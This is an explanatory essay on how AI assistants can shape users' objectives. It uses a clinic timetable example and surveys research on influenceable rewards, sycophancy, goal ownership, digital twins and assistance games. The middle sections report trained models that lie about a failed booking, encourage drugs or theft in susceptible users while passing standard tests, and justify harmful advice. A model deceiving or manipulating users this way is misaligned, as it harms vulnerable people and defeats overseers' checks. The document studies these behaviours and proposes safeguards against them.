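The new weights don't show how she arrived at them. She may have discovered that staff had been re-registering patients to improve the continuity figure, which is a good reason to lower its weight. Or the assistant may have steered her by repeatedly mentioning long waits and never mentioning the doctors' evenings.

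### When preferences can change

Researchers usually describe a program that acts over many steps as a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions open to the program, the probability that an action leads to each new state, and one fixed reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the reward function change as well. They define a dynamic-reward Markov decision process as

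M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, Rθ⟩

Here S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, and Θ is the set of cognitive states the person could be in. A cognitive state θ covers everything that affects her judgements, including her beliefs and emotions, and each θ has its own reward function Rθ. The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability that action *a* leads to the new state *s′* and the new cognitive state *θ′*. In the clinic, *s* could be the timetable, *θ* could be the manager's weights, and *a* could be either a change to the timetable or a remark to the manager.

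The same event can now have different scores under different values of θ. Carroll and colleagues call a process normatively ambiguous if no policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best by every reward function the person could come to have. The clinic case is ambiguous because plan B scores higher under the manager's fuller objective, while plan A scores higher under the weights she could be led to hold.

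Their main example is Bob, who starts out with no interest in conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI system either shows him conspiracy content or does nothing. The content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one, and if the system does nothing he goes back to his original state. Bob rates being shown the content at −100 in his original state and at +100 as a conspiracy theorist. His original self would never want to see the content, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, while his conspiracy-theorist self would always want to see it.

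Suppose doing nothing scores 0 and the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them. Showing him the content once gives a total of −100, twice gives 0, and three times gives +100. So over three or more steps, the system gets the highest total by converting Bob at once and keeping him converted.

Adding up ratings in this way is one of eight standards that Carroll and colleagues compare:

| Standard | Which ratings count | What the system does if Bob starts uninterested | Main weakness |
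|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | His rating at each step | Converts him, given three or more steps | Later approval can outweigh an early objection |
| Final | His ratings at the end | Converts him, even with one step | His earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial | His ratings at the start | Leaves him alone | If he had started as a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him one |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | It gives up on helping him improve on that course |
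| Constrained real-time | His rating at each step, but the system may not alter how his preferences develop | Leaves him alone | It often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | His current rating, one step ahead | Leaves him alone | The system is less capable, and some influence pays off at once |
| Privileged | Those of one state that someone has judged correct | Depends on the state chosen | Someone has to choose |
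| Unambiguous desirability | Every state he could be in must rate the policy at least as high as inaction | Leaves him alone | A single dissenting state can block a change |

Most of these standards protect Bob, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can also describe a case where the influence looks desirable. Bob could be a patient who dreads physiotherapy but is glad of it after the first session, and a system that left him alone would then be failing him. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so someone has to judge which changes are good.

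The initial standard has another problem, which Carroll and colleagues illustrate with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. A system serving his initial ambition would urge him to become a poet and then to remain one, though by then he would rate every step at −10. So a system that ignores later preferences can still change them.

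In the clinic, the final standard could reward exaggeration. If the assistant convinced the manager that a point of continuity was worth a whole day of waiting, she would be delighted with plan C, which she now ranks below B. Plan C would then score 75.6, far more than any plan scores by her present weights.

Unambiguous desirability has the opposite fault. Moving from A to B gains 1.8 points under her fuller objective but loses 1.4 under the weights that the assistant could lead her to adopt. If those weights count as ones she could come to hold, the standard rules out the improvement she wants today. Carroll and colleagues regard this caution as its main drawback. Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always meets the standard, so the standard would probably recommend it in many real situations.

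Carroll and colleagues argue that the problem already affects common training methods. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come closest to the real-time standard. Reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles the final standard, because people judge an answer after it has affected them. A model can then be rewarded for flattery or for hiding information.

Limiting how far ahead a system plans is not enough either. Carroll and colleagues study a simplified case with two possible reward functions and one irreversible change between them. They prove that a system that adds up real-time ratings over a long enough period will make the change if the average reward afterward can exceed the best average available without it. Shorter planning removes that incentive but can create others. For example, clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses users' trust only later, so a system that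 plans less far ahead has more reason to use it.

### What models learn from approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model would learn to influence users if it was rewarded for their approval. The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with prior safety training. Other language models played the users and gave the equivalent of a thumbs up or down. They trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

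In one setting, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to react badly to hearing about it, and the model learned to claim the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by things like drugs or theft, and rated it higher if it encouraged them. The model learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

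The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the therapy users susceptible. These users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the others seemed independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the susceptible users and gave the rest appropriate advice. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, it scored the same as it had before training. An average satisfaction score across hundreds of clinic managers could similarly hide the fact that an assistant misleads a few of them.

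Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little to reduce it in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the lying, but the trained model began talking users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

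Williams and colleagues wrote the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they acknowledge that one of their settings was unrealistic. The results therefore can't show how many real people would give such ratings, but they show that training can find susceptible users without anyone intending it, and that checks on average behaviour can miss the resulting behaviour.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) includes a live-chat experiment with real people on the effects of sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. The analysis adjusted for participants' demographics, personality and attitudes to AI. On the study's rating scales, sycophancy raised people's belief that they were in the right by 1.06 points and lowered their stated likelihood of repairing matters by 0.51. It also raised their rating of the responses by 0.38, their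 likelihood of returning by 0.51 and their trust in the system's performance by 0.30. The standard errors were all below 0.14, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

These figures describe what people said they would do, and they don't show how long the effects lasted. But they suggest that people prefer the assistant that distorts their judgement, so a developer who compared versions by user ratings or return visits might well choose the sycophantic one. Sycophancy can also prevent a useful revision. If a manager proposes to minimise waiting and the assistant calls this an excellent objective, the manager has less reason to look for what it leaves out.

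### Requirements that people don't notice

An assistant can shape an objective by filling in details, without arguing for anything. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoTrace, a program that traces such contributions. It uses a language model to break each goal in a conversation into requirements, the smallest conditions that someone could check separately. It then identifies who introduced or changed each requirement and which earlier messages may have prompted it. When the researchers checked samples by hand, CoTrace was right more than 90 per cent of the time.

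A study of 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning found that AI models accounted for 11 to 26 per cent of the contributions that shaped goals, and that they rarely set the overall aim. Their share was much larger for individual requirements, at 33 per cent in academic writing, 38 per cent in planning and 47 per cent in data analysis.

Those shares don't include requirements that users stated themselves after something the model did. In a small sample of these, 60 per cent followed a draft or other work by the model. A manager looking at plan B might type "no more than six hours of overtime" only because the plan has six, but a record of who wrote each line would credit the limit to her.

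Kim and colleagues also ran simulations in which language models played both the user and the assistant. When they encouraged the simulated user to be vague, the assistant's share of the requirements rose from 31 to 70 per cent. In a separate comparison, assistants contributed 43 per cent of requirements when they had to send a message before using a tool, and 25 per cent when they could act silently. Much of the assistant's influence thus depends on how detailed the request is and how designers set up the conversation. The correlation between the number of requirements and the quality of the output was almost exactly zero.

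In a study of real users, ten people planned a trip with a language model, rated each side's contribution, and rated it again after seeing CoTrace's analysis. Nine said they had noticed something they had been unaware of. One agreed with the final result but said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". Participants' ratings of how much the model had shaped the goals changed by an average of 1.6 points on a five-point scale. Some rose and others fell, with an average net drop of 0.4. Participants seem to have misjudged the model's role, but not to have consistently underestimated it. The study was small, and CoTrace's scores may have swayed the second ratings.

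### Goals that people don't feel are theirs

Openly giving someone a finished objective has a different drawback. *Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026) asked 470 American adults to write at least 100 words reflecting on the past year. It then randomly assigned them to write three personal goals themselves or to receive three that GPT-5.2 had written from their reflection. The second group had to retype their goals word for word, so that both groups did some typing. Two weeks later, 332 participants reported whether they had taken at least one concrete action towards each goal.

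In the table, the effect size *d* is the difference between the groups in standard deviations.

| Measure | Own goals | AI-written goals | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of formulation (1–5) | 3.70 | 4.69 | 2.26 |
| Feeling of ownership (1–7) | 6.22 | 4.19 | 1.38 |
| Commitment (1–7) | 6.05 | 4.53 | 1.19 |
| Reflects what I truly want (1–7) | 6.30 | 4.92 | 1.13 |
| Confidence of achieving it (1–7) | 5.70 | 4.98 | 0.62 |
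| Acted on at least two goals | 72.8% | 46.6% | |

A language model scored the goals on the five SMART criteria: specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. The AI-written goals scored higher on all five, and human raters who checked 90 of the goals agreed. But the AI-written goals led to less action. The loss of ownership was about 55 per cent larger among people with little general confidence in their own abilities, who Chi and colleagues think are the most likely to ask an AI system for help.

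Chi and colleagues conclude that ownership drives motivation. In their analysis, ownership accounted for about a third of the difference in action, although the confidence interval only just excludes zero. They assigned authorship at random but not ownership, so something else may have lowered both ownership and action. One candidate is poor fit, since people were less likely to agree that the AI-written goals reflected what they truly wanted. A model that has read one short reflection may write a relevant, well-formed goal that the person doesn't have. People writing their own goals could also choose things they were already about to do. The study measured action only by self-report.

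The practical advice for an assistant is similar under either explanation. Chi and colleagues recommend that the person write the first draft and the AI system suggest revisions, but they didn't test this arrangement. They cite a study by Schimpf and colleagues (2026) in which guidance from chatbots helped people write better goals but didn't increase their commitment.

Feeling that an objective is one's own is also an unreliable sign that it is free of influence. The manager who copied the six-hour overtime limit from a draft typed it herself and would probably say it was hers. Asking her whether an objective feels like her own can reveal that she hasn't adopted it, but not where it came from.

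### If all advice influences

Carroll and colleagues count a system as influencing someone's preferences if those preferences develop differently than they would have without it. By this definition, a colleague who tells the manager about a patient harmed by a missed note influences her, and so does a good textbook. Kanwal and Tran argue that influence is unavoidable and not bad in itself, and cite moral education and public health campaigns as deliberate attempts to change what people want. They also distinguish what a system does from the interaction around it, which designers control. Even an assistant that never offers an opinion has to list one plan first, and the order may influence which plan the manager prefers.

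A rule against all influence would also prohibit help. Researchers could measure how much influence an assistant has by giving it to half of a group of managers now and the other half later, then comparing the weights the two halves give their objectives before the second half receives it. But a good teacher would produce a difference too, so judging whether the influence is legitimate requires looking at how the assistant changed the managers' weights.

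One test is disclosure. The assistant should tell the manager that it suggested the lower weight for continuity and, if true, that its developer trains it on user ratings. This rules out influence that works only while hidden, but people can know about an influence and still give in to it. Disclosure can also change how people respond to good advice. Participants in the goal-writing experiment knew that an AI system had written their goals, and Chi and colleagues acknowledge that this may have lowered participants' feeling of ownership. Disclosure would make the manager's decision worse if it led her to reject a sensible weight because a machine proposed it.

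It also matters whether the assistant changed her mind with reasons she can assess. "The continuity figure includes patients who were re-registered last month" is something she can check. "Most managers find that continuity matters less over time" is harder to check and says little about her clinic. But true reasons can still mislead when the assistant chooses which ones to give. Users could evaluate the booking model's remark about the weather, but the model made it to avoid admitting that the booking had failed. Asking the assistant for its reasoning may not help. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being.

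A third requirement is a real choice among alternatives. If a manager sees only plan A, we can't say she preferred it. But whoever selects the alternatives can still control the outcome. Suppose the clinic could also run plans E and F from the wider search, and an assistant showed her only A, E and F. These score −2, −7.5 and −7 on her fuller objective, so she would pick A freely and for good reasons. The assistant would have kept plan B from her without changing any of her weights. It would be safer to let her ask for the best plan under her old objective, or to have a different program draw up the list.

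The most demanding test is whether the manager still endorses the revision in a neutral retest. This repeats the earlier check on whether a revision lasts, but someone other than the assistant shows her the plans, with the same figures for each and no recommendation. The retest should include plans that the original conversation never mentioned. With a weight of 0.02 on continuity and 0 on overtime, plan F scores −1.4 and beats plan A, which scores −3.2, even though F takes 60 hours of overtime. If she rejects F because of the overtime, she doesn't accept a weight of zero on it, even if she agreed to that weight earlier.

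A retest can detect persuasion that wears off or that depends on the assistant's presence, but not a lasting change. If Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, he will pass every retest for as long as he remains one. A retest can also reject a legitimate change if the manager has forgotten the facts that convinced her, so she needs access to them. No presentation is completely neutral, because someone has to decide which figures to include.

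Consent given in advance would help with lasting changes. Carroll and colleagues note that their model can't directly express preferences about how one's preferences should change, and suggest adding a way to do so. Before starting, the manager could say that the assistant may try to change her mind with evidence about patients' outcomes, but not with claims about what other managers do. Her original self would then have some say over how her views change. But she can't foresee every good reason for changing her mind, and a strict reading of her instructions would lock in her present views.

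None of these tests is enough alone, but they fail in different ways. If the manager knows who proposed the change, can check the reasons for it, has compared plan A with plan B, and still prefers A a month later, there are fairly good grounds for treating the new weights as hers. If she prefers A only while talking to the assistant, the clinic should keep her old weights.

### Safeguards for a changing objective

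The tests depend on evidence collected at the time. The record that Molinaro and colleagues propose would show who suggested each goal, and the findings on indirect influence are a reason to also include what the assistant showed just beforehand. An entry could read: "The manager lowered continuity from 0.1 to 0.02. The assistant had just shown her three plans with short waits and said that the continuity figure was unreliable." A colleague could then check whether the figure was unreliable.

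People still have to judge such a record, and they can disagree. Kim and colleagues asked two graduate students to review the same logs of students using AI for an assignment. The reviewers identified broadly similar patterns of use, but they marked one student's work very differently: one gave it 0 and the other kept the original mark of 100. The clinic should decide beforehand which kinds of contribution need a second look.

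Separating exploration from adoption, as Zhu and colleagues recommend, also keeps the manager from being rushed. The assistant can argue for unusual weights and show their effects, but a persuasive conversation can't immediately change the scheduler's objective.

Before she adopts a new objective, the assistant can score the plans chosen by the old and new weights under both sets of weights. Here the two sets disagree about moving from B to A, so unambiguous desirability would rule out the change. The clinic could instead let her make the change, but only after the full set of tests. If she raised the weight on continuity from 0.1 to 0.12, plan B would be best under both sets, and she could go ahead without those tests. The assistant's developer should also avoid training it only on her satisfaction with the new plan, because that would reward it for changing her weights.

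The last safeguard is to keep the old objective ready to run so that the clinic can go back to it, but this helps little if the influence has removed her wish to return. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about regularly relearning a person's preferences, since someone whose preferences have become locked in may confirm them each time. A new objective could instead expire after three months unless she adopts it again with the old objective's best plan shown beside it.

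Some effects of a timetable are also hard to undo. Patients who have moved to another doctor may not want to move back, and a doctor who resigned over the overtime is unlikely to return. The clinic could therefore try a new objective at one site first and let the doctors call for an early review. The doctors see the timetable's effects directly, and their views haven't been influenced by conversations with the assistant.

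## Deciding whether the learned objective is accurate enough to act on

By now the manager may have an objective that she has tested, revised and still accepts a month later. It is still an estimate of what she wants, and the clinic has to decide whether to use it to produce real timetables. Each of the usual checks can give a good result for a bad objective.

| Measure | What it checks | What it leaves untested |
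|---|---|---|
| Prediction of unseen choices | Whether the objective picks what she picks in new cases | Whether her choices serve what she wants, and cases unlike the test |
| Comparison with her own retest | How close the predictions come to her own consistency | Whether the answers she repeats are good ones |
| Endorsement | Whether she accepts the objective after seeing what it leads to | Plans nobody showed her, and whether persuasion produced her acceptance |
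| Outcomes under optimisation | How good the plan is that the scheduler finds | Other schedulers, and errors in the forecasts |

### How a person's inconsistency limits prediction

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a manager who holds the fuller objective picks plan B over plan A 86 per cent of the time. An assistant with her exact weights would always predict B and would be wrong whenever she mistakenly picked A, so its accuracy on this choice could not exceed 86 per cent.

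If she faced the same choice twice, her answers would agree only 76 per cent of the time (0.86² + 0.14²), because she could slip either time. Agreement on a retest is therefore a rough guide to the best possible prediction accuracy, and a very good model can exceed it. If she remembers her first answer and repeats it, agreement can instead overstate the best possible accuracy.

Choices between close plans are even harder to predict. Under the fuller objective, plan D, the invented timetable from the questioning stage, beats plan B by only 0.2 points. She would pick D 55 per cent of the time, and nobody could predict her choice more reliably than that. A wrong guess here loses her only 0.2 points, while choosing plan F over plan B loses her 6.8, but each counts as one mistake in an accuracy figure.

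### How well models predict individuals

The largest tests of individual prediction use "digital twins", language models that answer questions as a particular person would. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI system interview 1,052 American adults aloud for about two hours each. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The researchers then gave a language model each person's interview, survey answers or both, leaving out the answers it had to predict.

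The study became known for a figure of 85 per cent. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this is the raw rate of agreement divided by the rate at which participants reproduced their own answers when retested. Park and colleagues have since repeated the analysis with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model. Given both the interview and the survey answers, it chose exactly the person's answer to 72.8 per cent of the survey questions, which is 92 per cent of the rate participants achieved on the retest.

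In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) collected answers to 500 questions from 2,058 Americans and tested digital twins on 17 tasks, mostly classic experiments on judgement. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then invited the same people to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes.

The table gives raw accuracy. Park and colleagues counted exact matches. The other two studies gave partial credit for close predictions, so predicting 6 when someone answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scored 83 per cent.

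| Study | Random guessing | Nothing known about the person | Demographics only | Full personal data | Person's own retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | 35% | 59.3% | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Toubia and colleagues | 59.2% | – | – | 71.7% | 81.7% |
| Peng and colleagues | 62.9% | 73.4% | 74.6% | 74.8% | – |

For the "nothing known" column, Park and colleagues predicted that everyone would give the sample's most common answer, while Peng and colleagues used a language model without any personal information.

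Dividing a model's accuracy by the retest figure can make the model look better than it is. The twins in Toubia's study reached 88 per cent of retest accuracy, but random guessing reached 72 per cent, so the twins closed a little over half the gap between guessing and the retest. In Park's survey, personal data closed about two thirds of the gap between predicting the most common answer and the retest.

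Peng and colleagues found much less benefit. Twins given answers to 500 questions were not significantly more accurate than twins given 14 demographic facts. The full data helped the twins distinguish between people only slightly. Across outcomes, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers averaged 0.20 with full data and 0.15 with demographics alone, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Switching to other language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, didn't help much.

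A twin can improve on one of these measures without improving on the other. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. A model that predicts 3 for both is off by one point each time. A model that predicts 3 and 5 is also off by one point each time, but it puts the two people in the right order.

The studies probably disagree partly because they asked for different things. Survey answers are good evidence about other survey answers, and Park and colleagues found that about half the scored questions had answers that were stated in the interviews or could be inferred from them. A fifth of each interview provided most of the benefit, with 67.1 per cent accuracy compared with 69.4 per cent for the whole interview. Peng's participants, by contrast, faced many unfamiliar questions.

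Park's economic games, in which people weighed their own earnings against other people's, support this explanation. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions from the interview and survey missed the person's choice by 0.29 on average. Predicting the sample average for everyone missed by 0.28, and people's own choices differed by 0.21 when they played again. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that in an earlier version of the study, predictions from interviews had an accuracy relative to the retest of 0.83 on the survey but only 0.66 on the games. The games resemble the manager's problem more closely than the survey does, because she too has to decide how much of one good thing to give up for another.

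Predicting how a group's preferences are split is easier than predicting what each member prefers. Suppose 60 of 100 managers prefer plan A and 40 prefer plan B. A model that assigned these preferences to managers at random would reproduce the split but would be right about only 52 per cent of the managers on average. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, similarly found that LLM digital twins could reproduce average effects while giving little information about which people differed from the average. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports that many models that predict personality from people's writing also made predictions close to population averages.

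Some errors follow a pattern. Toubia and colleagues asked people whether they would take a vaccine that had a 5 per cent risk of death but protected them from a flu with a 10 per cent risk. About 45 per cent of people refused, compared with 4 per cent of the twins. Peng's twins did relatively badly on political questions and on questions where one answer made a person look good. They also didn't show the compromise effect, so a twin of the manager might miss that she likes plan B partly because it is in the middle. Predictions were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes.

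A twin that takes the safer vaccine may be closer to what some people would want on reflection. But if an assistant replaces the manager's answer with a more sensible one, it is no longer predicting her answer, and it needs her agreement before acting on the new one. The same applies to the proposal in *Guardian Angels* (Gwern, 2025) that a language model should emulate one user's values and preferences so that the user can concentrate on what is worth doing. On current evidence, the emulation would be least reliable on new trade-offs.

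### Accurate predictions and bad plans

Even an assistant that predicts the manager's choices almost perfectly can give her a bad timetable. Suppose no past timetable had more than ten hours of overtime, and the draft objective matches her fuller objective except that it subtracts nothing for overtime beyond the tenth hour. It then gives plans A, B and C the right scores and predicts her choices among them as well as possible.

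The assistant tests the draft on 1,000 timetables. One is plan F, which has 60 hours of overtime, and none of the others has more than ten. The draft gives F a score of 3 instead of −7 and scores all the others correctly, so its average error is only 0.01 points. But the scheduler picks the timetable with the highest score, which is F, and the regret is 6.8.

There is a simple limit on how bad this can get. Take the plan the scheduler picks and the plan that is really best, and let *p* be the share of test cases that whichever is rarer makes up. Then

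regret ≤ average error / p

This is true because the draft can put the wrong plan first only if its errors on the two plans add up to at least the regret. Each error is weighted in the average by how often its plan appears in the test. In the example, *p* is one in a thousand, so an average error of 0.01 allows a regret of up to 10. If plans B and F had each made up a tenth of the test cases, the same average error would have limited the regret to 0.1.

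A small enough average error is therefore reassuring if the test covers every plan the scheduler might pick, but no average error above zero is small enough if plans like F can be arbitrarily rare in the test. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) cites work on this problem by Fluri and colleagues, subtitled "Low training error does not guarantee low regret". In its own experiments with language models, a reward model's accuracy had only a weak positive correlation with the performance of the model trained on it, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce models that performed differently.

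One cause, according to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), is that benchmarks usually measure accuracy on a fixed collection of answers, but during training the reward model scores whatever the language model is now writing. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that those answers move steadily further from the ones the reward model learned from. Retraining the reward model at intervals, with more weight on examples that resemble the current answers, improved results on summarising and chatbot tasks. The clinic could similarly give more weight to the manager's judgements of timetables like those the scheduler now proposes, and ask her to judge more of these timetables.

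*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) similarly shows, in a theoretical analysis, that an agent with a nearly perfect average result in training may still pursue a proxy once it meets situations where the proxy and the real goal differ. The paper proves that an agent can't do this if it comes close to minimising its largest expected regret. This gives the clinic a reason to look at the worst plausible week as well as the average one.

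Covering every situation is still not enough if the assistant misunderstands what the person's judgements are about. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* proves this for an agent that moves around a cycle of three states. In one version that meets the theorem's conditions, the agent spends an average of ten steps in an ordinary state, where it earns nothing. It then loses 1 point in an intermediate state and earns 13 in a final state. A cycle takes 12 steps on average and earns 12 points, or 1 point per step.

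Suppose people compare the states by how promising the future looks from each one, but the learning method treats their answers as judgements of immediate reward. The learned reward is then 10 for the intermediate state and 12 for the final state, relative to the ordinary state. No other reward function would fit the comparisons better. But the agent can collect the learned 10 at every step by staying in the intermediate state, where it actually loses a point per step. A bonus for appointment slots could get into the manager's objective in the same way, without anyone proposing it.

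### Assistance games

In an assistance game, the setting of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an assistant can act while still uncertain about the reward function it shares with the person, without committing to one estimate of it. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Fern and colleagues (2014) and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016).

The game begins with a starting state and a set of reward parameters θ, drawn from a known distribution. In the clinic, θ would be the manager's weights. At each step *t*, the person chooses an action *aᴴ* knowing both the state *s* and θ. The assistant chooses an action *aᴿ* knowing the current state and everything that has happened so far, but not θ. Both receive the same reward, and the aim is to maximise

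J = E[Σ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ)]

where γ is the discount on later rewards. The assistant's best response is the rule for choosing actions that makes J as large as possible, given how the person behaves.

The assistant asks a question when the answer is likely to improve its later actions enough to outweigh the burden of asking, and it leaves a decision to the person when she is likely to make a better one. The formula has no explicit rule for either behavior. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this approach also removes an incentive to deceive, because the score depends on the real θ and not on the person's approval. In practice, this protection depends on having a good model of how people behave. The game also assumes that θ doesn't change, so it doesn't cover objectives that people form along the way.

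Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰, in which an assistant helps someone build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. The players gain 1 point for each correct block they place or remove and lose 1 for each incorrect one.

The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but it learned to build almost nothing. Early in training, most of its guesses about the house were wrong and lost points, so it scored better by doing nothing. AssistanceZero avoids this by separately predicting what the finished house will look like and what the person will do next. It uses both predictions to search through possible sequences of actions.

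Training also required a simulated person, which the researchers made by recording 18 building sessions with five people and combining imitation of their actions with some planning. With it, AssistanceZero built about 26 per cent of each house and cut the simulated person's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant that had learned by imitating a human helper built only 3 per cent.

Real people then built the same house alone and with different assistants. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than without help. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. When someone removed a block from a wall that was too high, AssistanceZero could infer the right height and remove the other extra blocks.

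This shows that assistance games can work with an enormous number of possible goals. But the participants could see a transparent blueprint of the finished house, so the study didn't test whether assistance games work when people are unsure of their goal. The clinic manager has no blueprint. Talking to her may be the best way to find out what she wants, but the assistant in the study couldn't ask questions in words.

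### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose the three sets of weights that fit the manager's earlier choices are still equally likely, and the clinic can now run plan D as well as A, B and C.

| Plan | Balanced weights | Continuity weights | Overtime weights | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | −0.2 | −1.1 | −9.6 | −3.63 |
| D | 0 | −1.8 | −6 | −2.6 |
| Whichever she prefers | 0 | −1.1 | −6 | −2.37 |

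If the assistant doesn't ask, it should choose D. If it asks and she answers without mistakes, it can give her whichever plan she prefers. The value of asking is the difference between the average results of these two approaches, which is the gain of 0.23 days of waiting worked out earlier for the question "B or D?". The assistant should ask if the question is less of a burden to her than 0.23 days of waiting.

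Suppose she would accept an extra 0.1 days of waiting to avoid the interruption. The question is then worth asking if her answer is reliable. If her mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry model, the value of asking falls to 0.09 days, which is less than 0.1, so the assistant should choose D without asking.

So far we have assumed that the choice affects only one month. If the clinic has to keep the timetable for a year, her answer matters twelve times as much but takes the same effort to give. Even allowing for mistakes in her answers, asking is now worth about 1.1, so the assistant should ask. The value of asking also depends on whether the clinic can change the timetable later. The next table assumes that answers are reliable and that the manager would recognise a wrong choice after one month.

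| How long the choice lasts | Value of asking first |
|---|---|
| One month | 0.23 |
| A year, with no changes allowed | 2.8 |
| A year, with a free change after one month | 0.23 |
| A year, with a change after one month that costs 3 points | 1.23 |

In the last row, D has a one in three chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the clinic would lose 0.7 in the first month and 3 by switching, perhaps because patients had to change doctors again. If the manager wouldn't notice the mistake, being allowed to change the timetable wouldn't help, and the value of asking would return to 2.8.

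The assistant can use the same arithmetic to decide when to wait. Suppose the clinic is running plan A, which scores −4.4 a month on average, and the manager is away for a month. If the assistant adopts D for the whole year, the expected total is −31.2. If it keeps A for a month, then asks her and adopts her preferred plan for the other eleven, the total is about −30.4, so waiting is better. But if the clinic can switch freely after the first month, the assistant should adopt D at once and change to her preferred plan when she returns, which gives about −28.6.

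These figures cover only the three weight sets, so they understate the value of a conversation that might bring up something the manager left out. When a choice is hard to reverse, the assistant should therefore be more willing to ask than these figures alone would justify.

### Advising instead of acting

An assistant can also suggest a plan and leave the decision to the manager. De Peuter and Kaski (2023) developed this approach in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* for problems such as designing a building, where people can't fully describe what they want. The assistant suggests an action, watches how the person responds, and updates its estimates of her reward function and her biases. This method doesn't contradict the proof that behaviour alone can't separate biases from preferences, because the assistant needs to start with a list of possible biases.

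In their model, the person first thinks of an action of her own. She then switches to the suggestion with probability

exp(βG) / (1 + exp(βG))

where G is how much better the suggestion is by her own estimate. With β = 1, she takes a suggestion that is 3.6 points worse only about 3 per cent of the time.

De Peuter and Kaski point out that an assistant that acts alone has to be more cautious, because nobody will stop its bad decisions. Suppose the manager has provisionally chosen plan D and the assistant is considering B. Imposing B would lower her average score from −2.6 to −3.63, but suggesting it would raise the average to −2.51. She would usually accept the suggestion if she held the continuity weights and almost always reject it if she held the overtime weights.

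In experiments with simulated people planning a day trip or managing a shop's stock, an assistant's advice led to better results than learning the reward function first and then automating the decisions. Letting the assistant act as well as advise improved the results further, but weakened the person's protection against its mistakes.

Users of the Poppins browser extension confirmed suggestions quickly, so real people may not examine them so carefully. If the manager tossed a coin to decide whether to accept plan B, her average score would be −3.12, worse than if the assistant had said nothing. A clinic that relies on her to catch mistakes should check that she does, for example by occasionally including a plan she has already rejected and seeing whether she rejects it again.
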